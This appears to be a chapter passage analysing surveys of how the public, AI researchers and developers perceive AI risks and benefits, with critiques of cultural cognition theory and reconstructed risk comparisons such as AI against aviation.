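The main explanation Dan Kahan proposes is identity-protective cognition. People depend on their friends, colleagues and neighbours for status and self-respect, and disagreeing with them on a disputed subject can put both at risk. So people are unconsciously inclined to believe what others in their group believe. A related cause is biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence that suits one's side and finding fault with the rest.

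The same inclination may affect whom people regard as an expert. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked participants to imagine that a friend reading up on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns had found a book and wanted to know whether its author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert". Participants saw the author's CV, which listed a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. In the nuclear version, half of them then read an extract saying that burying waste deep in bedrock was safe, and the other half read one saying that it would endanger people and the environment. The CV was the same in both cases, but participants were much more likely to call the author an expert when he took the side that people with their worldview usually take.

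The researchers then asked a large representative sample of Americans what most scientists thought about these subjects. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave very different answers. Both groups also misjudged the Academy's published position whenever it conflicted with the view they favoured. Neither side seems to have thought of itself as rejecting science.

The book experiment doesn't necessarily show bias. Someone who has good reason to think that buried waste will leak also has some reason to doubt an author who denies it, just as a patient might doubt a doctor who recommends smoking. It can be sensible to judge a source partly by its claims. To show bias, researchers have to find people who interpret new evidence differently despite having no earlier beliefs about the subject.

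If Kahan is right, risk estimates and risk tolerance are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Better testing may not resolve Ben's disagreement with Ana if his higher estimate comes partly from a distaste for large companies, because he may question the tests or the people who ran them.

### The white male effect

White men in the United States tend to rate many risks lower than women and members of ethnic minorities do, a pattern researchers call the white male effect. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, tried to explain it with a survey of 1,800 people. Racial differences in concern about the environment remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and political ideology, but disappeared once they took worldviews into account. Hierarchical values also reduced men's concern far more than women's. White men with strongly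 hierarchical values were so unconcerned that they accounted for the entire gap between white men and everyone else.

Kahan's group offers an explanation based on status. In a hierarchical way of life, men gain standing from positions in industry and government, so a claim that industry is dangerous threatens them personally. Women in the same way of life gain standing mainly as mothers and homemakers, so the claim threatens them less. The researchers found a similar pattern for guns, which they associate with the male roles of protector and provider.

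The survey shows which white men are unconcerned, but it is weaker evidence for why, because it did not measure whether they felt their status was under threat. They might also worry less because they have more control over dangerous technologies or gain more from them, and adjusting for income would only partly rule out these explanations.

### How much do worldviews explain?

Sjöberg criticised the psychometric scales for explaining little about individuals, and made the same criticism of cultural theory in 1998. Later surveys have also generally found modest effects. In Arkansas, for example, Borozdina and colleagues found that four worldviews, together with age, gender, education and income, explained about 13 per cent of the variation in people's concern about the environment.

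Worldview scales can help explain why organised groups take the sides they do on nuclear power, but they are a poor guide to what a particular person thinks. Defenders of worldviews as a predictor can reply that a dozen short statements measure a worldview crudely, which makes any real connection look weaker. They can also point out that worldviews did better than the alternatives in the national survey. That defence is fair, but worldviews may still be a weak predictor, because the alternatives were also weak.

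The scales also work badly in some other countries. In Britain, Claire Marris and colleagues found in 1998 that Dake's scales were unreliable and that people often scored high on rival worldviews. Borozdina and colleagues gave the same twelve statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. They tested how consistently people answered the three statements for each worldview, using a measure on which 1 is perfect consistency and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. Hierarchism scored 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, where agreeing with one hierarchist statement only weakly predicted agreeing with the others.

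Answers to the individualism questions were consistent with one another in both places, but strong individualists were less concerned than others about the environment in Arkansas and more concerned in Seoul. This is a more serious problem for the theory than an unreliable scale, because the questions did measure something in Seoul, and the result was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Kahan replies that researchers should write new survey statements for each country, because an American complaint about "welfare cheats" may mean little to a Swede. He adds that people with the same worldview may fear different dangers in different places, so hierarchists in England need not share American hierarchists' view of guns. The point about wording is reasonable, but if researchers may choose both the questions and the expected fears to suit each country, they can make almost any result fit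 the theory. The theory would be easier to test if they published their predictions before the survey.

Researchers also can't be sure that worldviews cause beliefs about risk, because they can randomly assign the texts people read but not their worldviews. Beliefs about risk could affect how people score on the individualism scale, since several of its statements are about regulation. Someone who has concluded that industry is dangerous will probably agree that the government should do more.

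The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that worldviews belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move between settings such as an office and a church. Kahan disagreed but thought researchers could test the idea by moving people at random between settings and seeing whether their fears changed. He knew of nobody who had tried.

### Would more information help?

The psychometric and cultural accounts imply different effects of informing the public. If people fear a technology partly because they don't understand it, as the psychometric account holds, explaining it should move most of them in the same direction, usually towards less fear. Explanation would do less to reduce dread, which persisted for nuclear power after the technology had become familiar. If people interpret information to suit their worldview, as the cultural account holds, explaining the technology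 could drive them further apart.

Kahan and colleagues tested this in 2009 with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it, so few participants had firm opinions. Some of the 1,850 participants received no information, and the rest read a balanced account of the risks and benefits. Without information, about 61 per cent of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the account, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians thought so.

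These percentages come from a statistical model that compares opposite corners of the worldview map, so they make the public look more divided than it was. Participants may also have had opinions about new technology in general. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of biased interpretation than the one about the book, because hardly anyone could have known enough about nanotechnology to have reason to doubt one half of the text.

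The same experiment casts doubt on the common argument that educating the public about a technology will make people less afraid of it. People who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more, but they were also less afraid of nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease and guns, and learning about nanotechnology can't have caused that. More probably, people who are relaxed about technology are quicker to read about it. Similarly, surveys in which frequent users of AI worry less about it than other people don't show that using AI reduces worry, because people who worry less may be quicker to use it.

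The strongest evidence against Kahan's pessimism comes from research on climate change. *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) describes an experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom read a short message about how widely scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Readers' estimates of the scientific consensus rose by about 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the control group. The paper reports no average backfire in any group across the political spectrum, either in its own data or in other teams'.

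Kahan had argued that in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, the message changed little besides what people thought scientists believed. In the larger experiment, the message also changed other beliefs slightly. Belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the control group.

The two results are compatible, and van der Linden and colleagues more or less accept this when they write that culture and evidence can both influence beliefs. The nanotechnology text contained points for both sides, so readers could take what suited them. The climate message made one claim, so readers had much less to choose from. A long safety report on an AI model, with good results in some tests and bad ones in others, is more like the nanotechnology text. Publishing it may be right for other reasons, but it might not bring Ana and Ben closer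 to agreement.

People's response to a warning can also depend on the remedy they expect to follow from it. In another of Kahan's experiments, participants read one of two versions of a newspaper article about a scientific report on global warming. Both gave the same findings, but in one the scientists recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other, more nuclear power. Individualists and hierarchists were more likely to believe the findings when the remedy was nuclear power. Warnings about AI often come with a call for licensing or a pause, and some people may reject the warning because they oppose the remedy.

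### Worldviews and fear of AI

There is little direct evidence about worldviews and AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) comes closest for the United States. It uses a statistical method to sort 5,255 adults into classes with similar answers to nine questions from an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six questions covered particular worries, such as job losses and impersonation, and three covered enthusiasm, trust and regulation.

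Rafe and colleagues settled on four classes of adults. The largest, at 43 per cent, was "very concerned" about most of the dangers they were asked about. Another 29 per cent were "extremely concerned" about nearly all of them, and 18 per cent were "somewhat concerned". The remaining 11 per cent had mixed views and were the most enthusiastic about AI. People in the most worried class also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious than the other classes did. The researchers take this as support for cultural theory, since fears of different hazards went together.

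That conclusion is too strong. The study did not measure worldviews, and according to cultural theory, people fear selectively. An individualist should be relaxed about pollution but alarmed by something else. People who worry about everything could be anxious, or they could habitually choose the last option on a scale. The second explanation is plausible here because three of the four classes differ mainly in whether their members chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely".

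Demographics barely predicted which class a person in the study belonged to. Age, gender, race, education, income, region, party and ideology together improved the model's fit by only 2.5 per cent. Gender mattered most. Men had about twice the odds of women of being in the least worried class rather than the largest one.

Differences by race did not follow the usual pattern. Black respondents had higher odds than white respondents of being extremely concerned, as the white male effect would suggest, but Hispanic respondents had higher odds of being in the least worried class. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a poll by a left-leaning group in December 2025, also found that men were more favourable to AI than women, and that voters of colour were generally more positive than average. So men seem to be less worried about AI than women, but white people are not clearly less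 worried than people of colour. An explanation based on white men defending their place in a hierarchy doesn't fit this pattern well.

### Has AI become a party issue?

In the 2024 data, party made little difference to how worried people were. Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being extremely concerned, though people with more conservative views had slightly lower odds. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that Republicans and Democrats were still about equally concerned in late 2025.

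Voters in both parties also favour caution. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) described, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of both parties chose caution, though the share was higher among Democrats. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* covers an AI Policy Institute poll in which 64 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that three surveys in 2025 showed bipartisan opposition to stopping states from regulating AI.

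Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom they trust. Anderson and Bishop found a wide partisan gap in confidence that the United States would regulate AI well. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap was 12 points by May 2026. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and other companies involved in AI.

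Opinions of AI in general may also be starting to divide by party. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded in February, from Ipsos data, that Republicans and Democrats still largely agreed. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, but so did 64 per cent of independents. Voters were almost evenly split on which party would handle AI better, which suggests that AI is a less partisan issue than climate change.

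By spring 2026, then, Americans were divided by party more over the AI industry and its regulators than over AI's dangers. That is closer to Eve's reason for opposing the release than to Ben's. Worldviews change slowly, so they alone can't easily explain a gap that grew so much in two years. More likely, voters took cues from their parties after the White House changed hands. Kahan could answer that this is how identity protection begins, once people associate a technology with one side. These polls all predate the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026, so they cannot show whether party opinion has hardened since.

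## How differently do the public, experts and developers see AI?

In surveys that compare AI experts with the public, the experts are more positive about AI. The two groups differ mostly on how much good they expect AI to do. Experts worry as much as the public about several harms, including misinformation. Evidence about developers is far scarcer because few surveys separate them from academics.

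### The same 71 futures, rated by two groups

In the most detailed comparison, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The study appeared in a journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), but Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the answers date from early 2023.

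The 71 statements ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI destroying humanity. Each person rated a random 15 of them, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each statement. They judged how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how harmful to society and how useful. They also said whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true, which the researchers call its value. Each scale had six points and no neutral middle. The researchers left social harm out of the analysis because its ratings closely followed those for personal risk.

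In the table, −1 is the lowest possible rating, 0 the midpoint and +1 the highest.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 0.252 | 0.127 |
| Personal risk | 0.193 | 0.347 |
| Benefit | 0.153 | −0.052 |
| Value | −0.040 | −0.197 |

Experts thought these future scenarios were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, but their average value rating was still slightly negative. The averages depend on which scenarios were listed, and many were grim, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either group's score.

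Experts and the public ranked the futures in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings. Both saw great danger in criminals misusing AI, and both welcomed AI that diagnoses illness. They disagreed about letting AI decide on the treatment, which experts rated at 0.39 and the public at −0.15. Experts rated some social harms more negatively than the public did, including AI dividing society (−0.78 against −0.40) and AI monitoring people's behaviour in public (−0.51 against −0.22). These individual figures are rough because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

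### Different ratings or different weights?

The public might value AI less because it sees more risk and less benefit, or because it gives risk more weight. This resembles the difference between Ben, who estimates a higher risk than Ana, and Carla, who accepts Ana's estimate but tolerates less. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation for each group that predicts people's value ratings from their ratings of risk and benefit:

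- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The first number in each equation is a baseline, the value predicted for someone who rates both risk and benefit at 0. The other two are the weights given to risk and benefit. Experts give benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gives it about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues treat this as an important difference between the groups, in addition to their different ratings.

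One way to see how much the weights matter is to put the public's average ratings through the experts' equation. Brauner and colleagues do not report this calculation, which is made here from their published coefficients:

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) = −0.20

The public's average is also −0.20, so people who rated AI as the public does but weighed their ratings as experts do would be just as negative about AI as the public is. The table gives all four combinations.

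| | Experts' equation | Public's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Public's ratings | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In this study, the public and experts value AI differently because they rate its risks and benefits differently, not because they weigh them differently. With the experts' weights, the public's lower rating of benefit accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 gap in value, and its higher rating of risk accounts for about 0.03. The German public looks more like Dev, who sees little use in the model, than like Ben or Carla.

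The result depends on the experts' lower baseline, which cancels out the increase of about 0.06 that their smaller weight on risk would, by itself, produce in the public's score. Nobody knows what the baseline stands for, so it could reflect some other difference in how the groups judge AI. The experts' equation is also imprecise because it comes from only 119 people. The published standard errors suggest a margin of roughly 0.06 either way, but an exact figure would require the raw data.

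Brauner and colleagues also fitted a second pair of equations to the average ratings of the 71 scenarios instead of to individuals' ratings, which offers a partial check. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives −0.28, which is lower than the public's own score. So the way experts weigh things again doesn't explain why they are more positive.

The ratings themselves are harder to interpret. The public rated the risk of AI destroying humanity at 0.42 and the risk of AI supervising people's private lives at 0.67, and experts ranked them in the same order. People presumably took into account how unlikely extinction seemed to them, but they may also have answered quickly and by feel, as the affect heuristic describes. The ratings are risk perceptions, so they aren't the same as Ben's estimate. The value question measured whether people would welcome a future, not how much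 risk they would accept to get it, so the two groups could give identical value ratings and still disagree about whether a company may release a model.

### American experts and the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11 per cent of the public.

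Expectations of benefit differed just as much. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The Pew study by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 73 per cent of experts and 23 per cent of the public expected it to improve how people do their jobs. Experts were also about three times as likely as the public to think that AI would benefit them personally.

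The gap varied much more by subject when Pew asked about particular harms. The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned.

| Concern | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Job losses | 25 | 56 |

Experts may worry less about jobs because they know more about what AI can do, or because they expect their own skills to stay in demand. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

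Most of the public (59 per cent) and most experts (55 per cent) had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Most also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (62 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of experts). Both groups worried more that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far. More than half of these experts share Eve's doubts about companies, so an objection like hers does not imply ignorance of the technology.

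Pew Research Center surveyed the public again in June 2026, but apparently not the experts. Of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 per cent in 2024, and 9 per cent were more excited. Concern is rising among young adults, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026).

Opinions of AI hardly changed even though far more people were using it. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 to 49 per cent in two years. However, Pew Research Center (2026) changed that question this year, which may explain some of the rise.

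Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still relied on the 2024 expert survey (Rossi, 2026, *When experts and the public see AI differently*). Models have improved greatly since that survey, and experts may have become more hopeful, more alarmed or both.

### What AI researchers worry about

A larger survey had broadly similar results to the German calculation. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London emailed nearly 100,000 authors of recent AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They reused many questions from earlier surveys of the British public to compare the answers.

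Researchers and the public held very different opinions of AI's benefits, as the team had expected, but were much closer on its harms. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, against 57 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. When they picked harms from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Their choices differed from fourth place down, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put less social contact.

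O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. The team takes this to suggest that extinction is too prominent in public debate.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the question shows what is most on researchers' minds, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who sees a small but serious chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is happening already. The team also put answers about keeping AI under human control in a separate category, which drew 4 per cent.

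Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into groups according to how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Group | Scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
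| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and it was twice the size of the group that was simply positive. Many scientists therefore see large benefits in AI without thinking it is safe, which departs from the usual inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

### The missing developers

Brauner and colleagues recruited their experts through academic contacts and from lists of recent authors and conference speakers, but they describe them as people who design and advance the technology, and discuss the results as a gap between developers and the public. An academic who studies machine learning has no say in whether a company like OpenAI releases a model. Half of the experts had five years' experience or less, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

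Two of the surveys allow some comparison between company staff and academics. In Pew's, 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Company researchers did not always side with their industry. In the London survey, 43 per cent of them thought AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47 per cent of academics who thought so. Slightly more company researchers than academics named jobs as their greatest worry (9 per cent against 7 per cent).

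There is very little evidence on developers, only a few answers from 2024. Neither survey gives separate results for the companies that build frontier models or for the executives who decide on releases, and a "private company" could be a bank with a small machine-learning team. The London team found its participants through published papers, so it missed staff whose employers keep their work secret. It warns that such people will become harder to reach as research moves into companies.

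The difference in trust has more than one possible explanation. Company staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. People who distrust AI companies may refuse to work for them, and employees have a financial reason to think well of their employer. These explanations have different implications for whose judgment deserves more weight, but the surveys do not test them.

### Differences between countries

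For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), the German team asked people in Germany and China to rate the same 71 scenarios. Chinese participants rated AI's value at 0.20 on average, and German participants rated it at −0.12. The Chinese participants also rated risk lower (0.04 against 0.18) and benefit higher (0.22 against 0.07). They weighted risk and benefit about equally, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk.

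These results can't support conclusions about either country. The analysis covered 60 people in China and 52 in Germany, whom the researchers recruited through their own social networks. A graduate student passed the survey on to friends, colleagues and family in China. Most participants were well educated and in their twenties or early thirties. Only about 11 Germans rated each scenario, which produced some strange results. The German participants gave AI that increases social justice a risk rating of 0.83, the highest on the list, whereas the German public in the larger study gave it 0.28.

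Larger surveys also find national differences. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2021 study of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, where worry dominated in Australia, Canada and the United States, and excitement dominated in India, Brazil and Nigeria. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found a mix of concern and excitement but widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality.

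Attitudes to military AI vary less between countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, and found only moderate differences. In every country, people gave the least support to weapons that kill without human control. The best predictor of support for military AI was how much benefit people saw in AI generally. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some people see a dangerous technology as one their country can't do without. This may not apply to civilian AI, but it is another case where high perceived risk does not mean low tolerance.

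### How samples and questions change the gap

The experts in these surveys differ from the public in more than expertise. In the German study, 78 per cent of experts were men, compared with 48 per cent of the public, and the experts' median age was about 14 years lower. The comparison of average ratings does not adjust for sex or age. The experts also answered in English and the public in German.

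The surplus of men among Pew's experts explains little of the gap between them and the public. Among the experts, 53 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women were more excited than concerned. If half of the experts had been women, about 42 per cent of the group would have been more excited, instead of 47. Even 42 per cent is almost four times the share among the public.

Low response rates are a bigger worry. Fewer than one in twelve of the researchers the London team contacted completed its survey, and Bao's team had a similar rate. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to reply, and nobody knows which way that would skew the results. The London study also compares researchers from 92 countries, surveyed in 2024, with the British public, surveyed in 2023, though the team found no major differences between its British researchers and the rest.

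The wording of a question can make the same disagreement look large or small. Pew's general question about excitement and concern makes experts and the public look like opposites, but in the German study by Brauner and colleagues, the gap in value is only 8 per cent of the scale. Pew counted how many people were more excited than concerned, or the reverse, while the German study averaged ratings of many specific futures, some of which nearly everyone likes or dislikes.

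Groups can appear to disagree because one has more "don't know" answers. In the British comparison, 37 per cent of the public wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's work, compared with 47 per cent of academic researchers. But a quarter of the public said they didn't know, against 5 per cent of researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was about 49 per cent in both groups.

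A middle option has a similar effect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can, including 37 per cent in Pew's latest. That leaves only 9 per cent positive in both Pew's survey and Gallup's. The German scales had no middle, so people with mixed feelings had to lean one way. But in all five American surveys, whatever the wording, more people were negative about AI than positive.

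## How much AI risk will people accept?

Someone may think AI is very dangerous and still want it for the medicines it could produce, so a person's opinion of AI doesn't show how much risk they would accept from it. To measure risk tolerance, survey researchers have to ask people whether they would accept a drawback, such as a delay or a lost benefit, in exchange for safety.

Most polls about AI catastrophe measure only how risky AI seems, and their results depend heavily on wording. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll in which 27 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) covers a Yahoo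 News survey in which 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

*民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the results of a September 2026 Politico poll of Americans. In the poll, 63 per cent thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate, but only 48 per cent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems. So at least 15 per cent thought the risk was moderate or greater but did not support a pause. To make AI safer, 43 per cent would accept the United States falling behind other countries, while 37 per cent preferred to take the risk and lead.

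### Waiting ten years for safer AI

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 asked 933 Australians about more specific trade-offs. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) presents the main results. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

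The ten-year delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, or 0.45 points per year of delay. People who supported it would give up a year of advanced AI for a reduction of that size, and some would do so for a smaller one. If the 50-year delay lowered the risk by the same 4.5 points, its supporters would be giving up each year for a reduction of only 0.09 points.

This rate treats every year of delay as equally useful, although the first few years might remove most of the risk. The question also presupposed that waiting would reduce the risk. A real delay might achieve much less if developers in other countries kept building AI, or if safety research made little progress.

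A ten-year wait looks less cautious than it sounds when its effect is counted in lives. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, 4.5 percentage points of risk would amount to 360 million expected deaths, or 36 million for each year of delay. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if AI could immediately start preventing more than half of them. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the figure would be 3.6 million a year, and better medicine might conceivably save that many. Ana would still wait, because she wants ten lives' worth of benefit for every expected death, which would be 36 million lives' worth a year. A person can therefore support this delay without being more cautious than Ana, the only one of the five who supported the release.

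Support for delay also depends on what people think they would miss. Dev sees little use in AI, so he would lose little by waiting, whatever his tolerance for risk. The German survey in the previous section suggests that many people share his view of AI's usefulness.

The question about a 1 per cent risk deals with this problem by offering an enormous benefit. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 per cent risk shortens the life of a person with 40 years left by 0.4 years on average. The reward is about 20 years, or 50 times as much, before counting the benefit to the climate. Refusing this offer implies being at least as strict as Carla, who demanded benefits worth 50 lives for every expected death.

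But people could have other reasons to refuse. They may count the future generations who would never be born, doubt that anyone could keep such a promise, or not want to live 20 years longer. They may also believe nobody has the right to gamble with humanity, whatever the odds.

### Is AI 4,000 times too dangerous?

Noetel compares AI with aviation and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than Australians expect it to be, or 30,000 times if AI experts are right. He gives the inputs but not the calculation. The risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million, and flying kills about 150 people a year. Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 to 12 per cent.

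Those two percentages match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest that defined a catastrophe as an event killing more than a tenth of humanity. People with strong forecasting records gave about 2 per cent, and AI experts gave 12. For extinction, they gave about 0.4 and 3 per cent respectively. The table uses these numbers to reconstruct Noetel's claim, on the assumption that a catastrophe short of extinction would kill exactly a tenth of 8 billion people, with the deaths spread evenly over 75 years.

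| | Skilled forecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 0.4% | 3% |
| Chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | 1.6% | 9% |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 45 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 600,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 4,000 | 28,000 |

The results are so close to Noetel's that he probably used a similar method. His article compares AI's risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which also fits, since 600,000 deaths a year is about 330 per crash.

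This reconstruction compares worldwide deaths per year on both sides, so the units match. But aviation's annual toll depends on how much people fly as well as on how safe planes are. If everyone flew twice as often, the ratio would fall from 4,000 to 2,000 without any change in the safety of planes or AI. The ratio also differs for an individual. An average of 600,000 deaths a year gives each person a 1 in 13,000 annual risk, equal to the risk of about 2,250 flights. For someone who takes four flights a year, AI would be about 560 times as dangerous as flying.

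The comparison also sets actual deaths against an average of opinions about something that may never happen. Even the AI experts thought there would probably be no catastrophe by 2100. Spreading the deaths over 75 years treats one possible disaster as a steady toll, which hides what people dread most, many deaths at once. By the same method, AI would be only half as dangerous as the world's roads, which kill about 1.2 million people a year.

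The weakest step is inferring the figure of 150 deaths from the survey answer. Respondents said that AI systems should be as safe as aviation, but they did not choose a number of deaths. They may have been thinking of a chatbot or a self-driving car, or of inspections and crash investigations. Asking for airline safety is also easy when the question leaves out what people would have to give up for it.

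The general conclusion that AI falls short of aviation's safety record is still more certain than the exact number. Aviation would cause about 11,000 deaths over 75 years, which equals the expected deaths from a 1 in 700,000 chance of human extinction. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher must accept the conclusion, and nearly all the forecasts in this debate are far higher.

The same calculation shows that the SARA answers do not give a single limit on acceptable risk. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is about 7,000 times greater than the aviation level. If the half who did not reject that risk were willing to accept it, then at least 44 per cent of respondents both demanded airline-level safety and accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction. They were not necessarily being inconsistent, because the 1 per cent risk came with 20 extra years of life and a solution to climate change, and how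 much risk is acceptable depends on the benefits.

### The alternative on offer

In an American survey, support for banning more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems until research proved them safe, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. Only 21 per cent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

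Support for banning local data centres similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included safety rules. An opponent of AI could quote the 63 per cent and a developer the 21 per cent, though both figures describe the same voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans also wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The institute paired most options with their strongest objection, which is better than asking whether people favour safety. But it described the standards as preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, without stating how much money or how many years they would take. Voters may have chosen them to get both safety and progress. The survey therefore measures which policy people prefer more than how much they would give up for it.

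The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's (2026) survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, conducted in December 2025 and reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between two proposals that varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because respondents judged each proposal as a whole, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected their choices.

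Respondents chose roughly 56 per cent of the proposals that put safety first and roughly 44 per cent of those that didn't. This 12-point difference was about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The gap looks smaller because both proposals in many pairs had the same aim. If the aims were assigned independently at random, respondents chose the safety-first proposal in about 62 per cent of the pairs where the aims differed. In SARA, 72 per cent of Australians chose managing risks over driving innovation when asked about that choice alone.

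The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Many of those who decide on AI releases belong to this group. The experiment did not measure how much innovation anyone would give up, because it presented "safety" and "innovation" as labels without amounts.

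### Does using AI mean accepting its risks?

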